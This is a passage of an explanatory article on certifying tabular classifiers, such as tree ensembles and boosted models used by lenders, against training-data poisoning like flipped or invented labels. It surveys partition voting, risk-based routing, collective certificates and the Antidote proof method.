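The study reports no certificates. A vote among 21 forests can withstand at most ten flips, while 10% of the spam training set is 290 records, so the benefit at that level of poisoning is an experimental result without a proof. The researchers also tried random damage to features, which lowered a single forest's performance by only about 0.4 points on average, and voting did not help.

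Their way of dividing the data would also limit any certificate to label flips. The hash covers the features but not the label, so a flipped label affects only one forest. A further step deals the records in each hash group to the forests in turn, so that all the forests get a similar mix. If an insider edits a feature, that record leaves its group, and every later record in the group may move to a different forest.

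### Sending suspicious records to one model

In a 2025 follow-up from the same group in Milan, Bena and colleagues assigned records to models by risk instead of by hash. They rated a record as risky if its position looked suspicious relative to the boundary between the classes, its neighbours or the centre of each class. The most successful version sent all the riskiest records to a single model, so they could corrupt only one vote.

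They flipped 2% to 11% of the labels, all from the positive class, and used 3 to 33 models. On the spam table, a single model's recall averaged 0.804 under attack. Hash-based voting raised this by 0.014 and the risk-based version by 0.020. The risk-based gain was 0.047 with at least 6% of the labels flipped, but at 5% or below, the risk-based versions did slightly worse on average than one ordinary model.

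The idea failed on the musk table. Even when the researchers gave the method an exact list of the false records, recall fell to 0.722, compared with 0.793 for a single model. They attribute this to the table's small size and to the concentration of poison in a few clusters of similar molecules, so that moving those records left most of the models with too few examples of those kinds of molecules.

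Even the gains on spam are probably overstated, because the researchers set the risk thresholds separately for each attack, and a lender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The certificate also no longer holds, because the method calculates the ratings from the whole table, so one false label can change the ratings of other records and send them to different models.

### How many decisions a certificate covers

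Chen and colleagues calculated certificates on two tabular datasets, each with about 35,000 training records and 10,000 test cases. They used Bayes classifiers on bank data and support vector machines on electricity data. Neither type of model uses trees. The results below are for 20 models, each trained on a separate twentieth of the data.

| Votes the attacker can change | Bank: certain not to change | Bank: also correct | Electricity: certain not to change | Electricity: also correct |
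|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 99% | 77% |
| 3 | 73% | 58% | 97% | 76% |
| 5 | 49% | 39% | 94% | 75% |

Five votes correspond to five invented or deleted records, or two edited ones. That is a tiny fraction of a table of 35,000, yet half of the bank predictions already have no guarantee against changes of that size. Some of them might stay the same under any real attack that small, because the certificate assumes that one record can always reverse a model's vote.

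Ordinary bagging, which draws each model's records at random, did much worse and certified nothing on either table with a budget of two. By chance, a few records end up in six or more of the 20 samples, so altering two of them could affect more than half of the models.

The percentages come from a collective certificate, which bounds how many of the 10,000 predictions a single attack could change at once. Certifying each prediction separately assumes the attacker can corrupt a different set of models for each one, which no real attacker could do. The difference between the two methods was modest. At five votes on the bank table, the collective method certified 4,930 predictions and the separate method certified 4,686.

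A lender can make the same calculation for its own boosted models. With 50 models and a labeller who might flip ten labels, the lender would count the approvals in the trusted set that have at least 36 votes and the refusals that have at least 35. Borderline applicants, whose decisions an insider can most easily change, will have no certificate.

Proving how many flips each model can withstand can strengthen the guarantee. If reversing any one of the 38 approving models took at least three flips, forcing a tie would take 39 flips instead of 13. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the number for each model and then find the fewest flips that could overturn the vote. On a set of small photographs, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips, at the median, than 1,000 models with the usual certificate. The method needs a proof for each model, which they supply for neural networks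 and linear classifiers but not for trees.

### Proofs for a single decision tree

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) offers such a proof for simple trees. It assumes that an attacker has added up to n records to the table and that nobody knows which ones. A prediction is safe if removing any set of up to n records and retraining the tree would not change it. Retraining on every possible table would take far too long, as with the search for the worst set of flips.

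Their program, Antidote, analyzes all these tables at once by computing with ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose nine training records reach a leaf and seven of them repaid. If any two records are removed, the share that repaid lies between 5/7 and 1, so the leaf still predicts repayment.

The removals might also change the splits. Antidote calculates the best and worst score each split could have and keeps every split that could score best. It then follows the applicant through all of them. If every route ends in the same prediction, Antidote has proved that the removals can't change it. It doesn't need to build the rest of the tree, because one applicant takes only one path through it.

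The researchers tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on three small tables of data on flowers, breast X-rays and tumours, with 120 to 664 training records each. They also used 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, in both greyscale and black and white. For trees of depth 2 on the greyscale images, Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions safe against 64 added images, about 0.5% of the training set. The average proof took about 13 minutes. The largest number of added images the paper highlights is 192, or 1.5%, for a single digit.

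When Antidote fails to find a proof, the prediction may still be safe, because the ranges include combinations that could never occur. Deeper trees make this worse and slow the program down. On the black-and-white images with 64 added records, the average time rose from half a second at depth 2 to more than 15 minutes at depth 4. On the greyscale images at depth 3, every attempt ran past the one-hour limit, even with only 0.05% of the records in doubt. That is discouraging for lenders, because incomes and loan amounts also have many possible values.

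The proof also covers only added records, such as invented loans, so it would not apply to a clerk who flips the label of a real one. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) extends the approach by letting the user specify possible errors in the data, such as false labels or missing records, and limit them to one group. A lender could in principle check whether a decision would stay the same if ten labels among self-employed borrowers were false, though still only for a single tree.

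### No certificate yet for a single boosted model

As of December 2026, no published method appears to certify a single gradient-boosted model against poisoning. Extending Antidote's ranges to boosting would be difficult, because any uncertainty about the first tree carries over into the later ones. After dozens of trees, the ranges would probably be too wide to prove anything.

Recent work has concentrated on models other than boosted trees. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates the smallest number of labels that would have to change to reverse one prediction. It suggests that people could use those labels to contest a decision. For example, a refused loan applicant could ask the lender to check them for errors. Identifying such labels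 would be just as useful for boosted trees.

Certificates against evasion exist for collections of trees. They prove that small changes to an applicant's details won't alter a finished model's decision, but they don't cover changes to the training data. A lender whose supplier advertises a "certified robust" XGBoost model should ask whether the certificate covers poisoning or only evasion.
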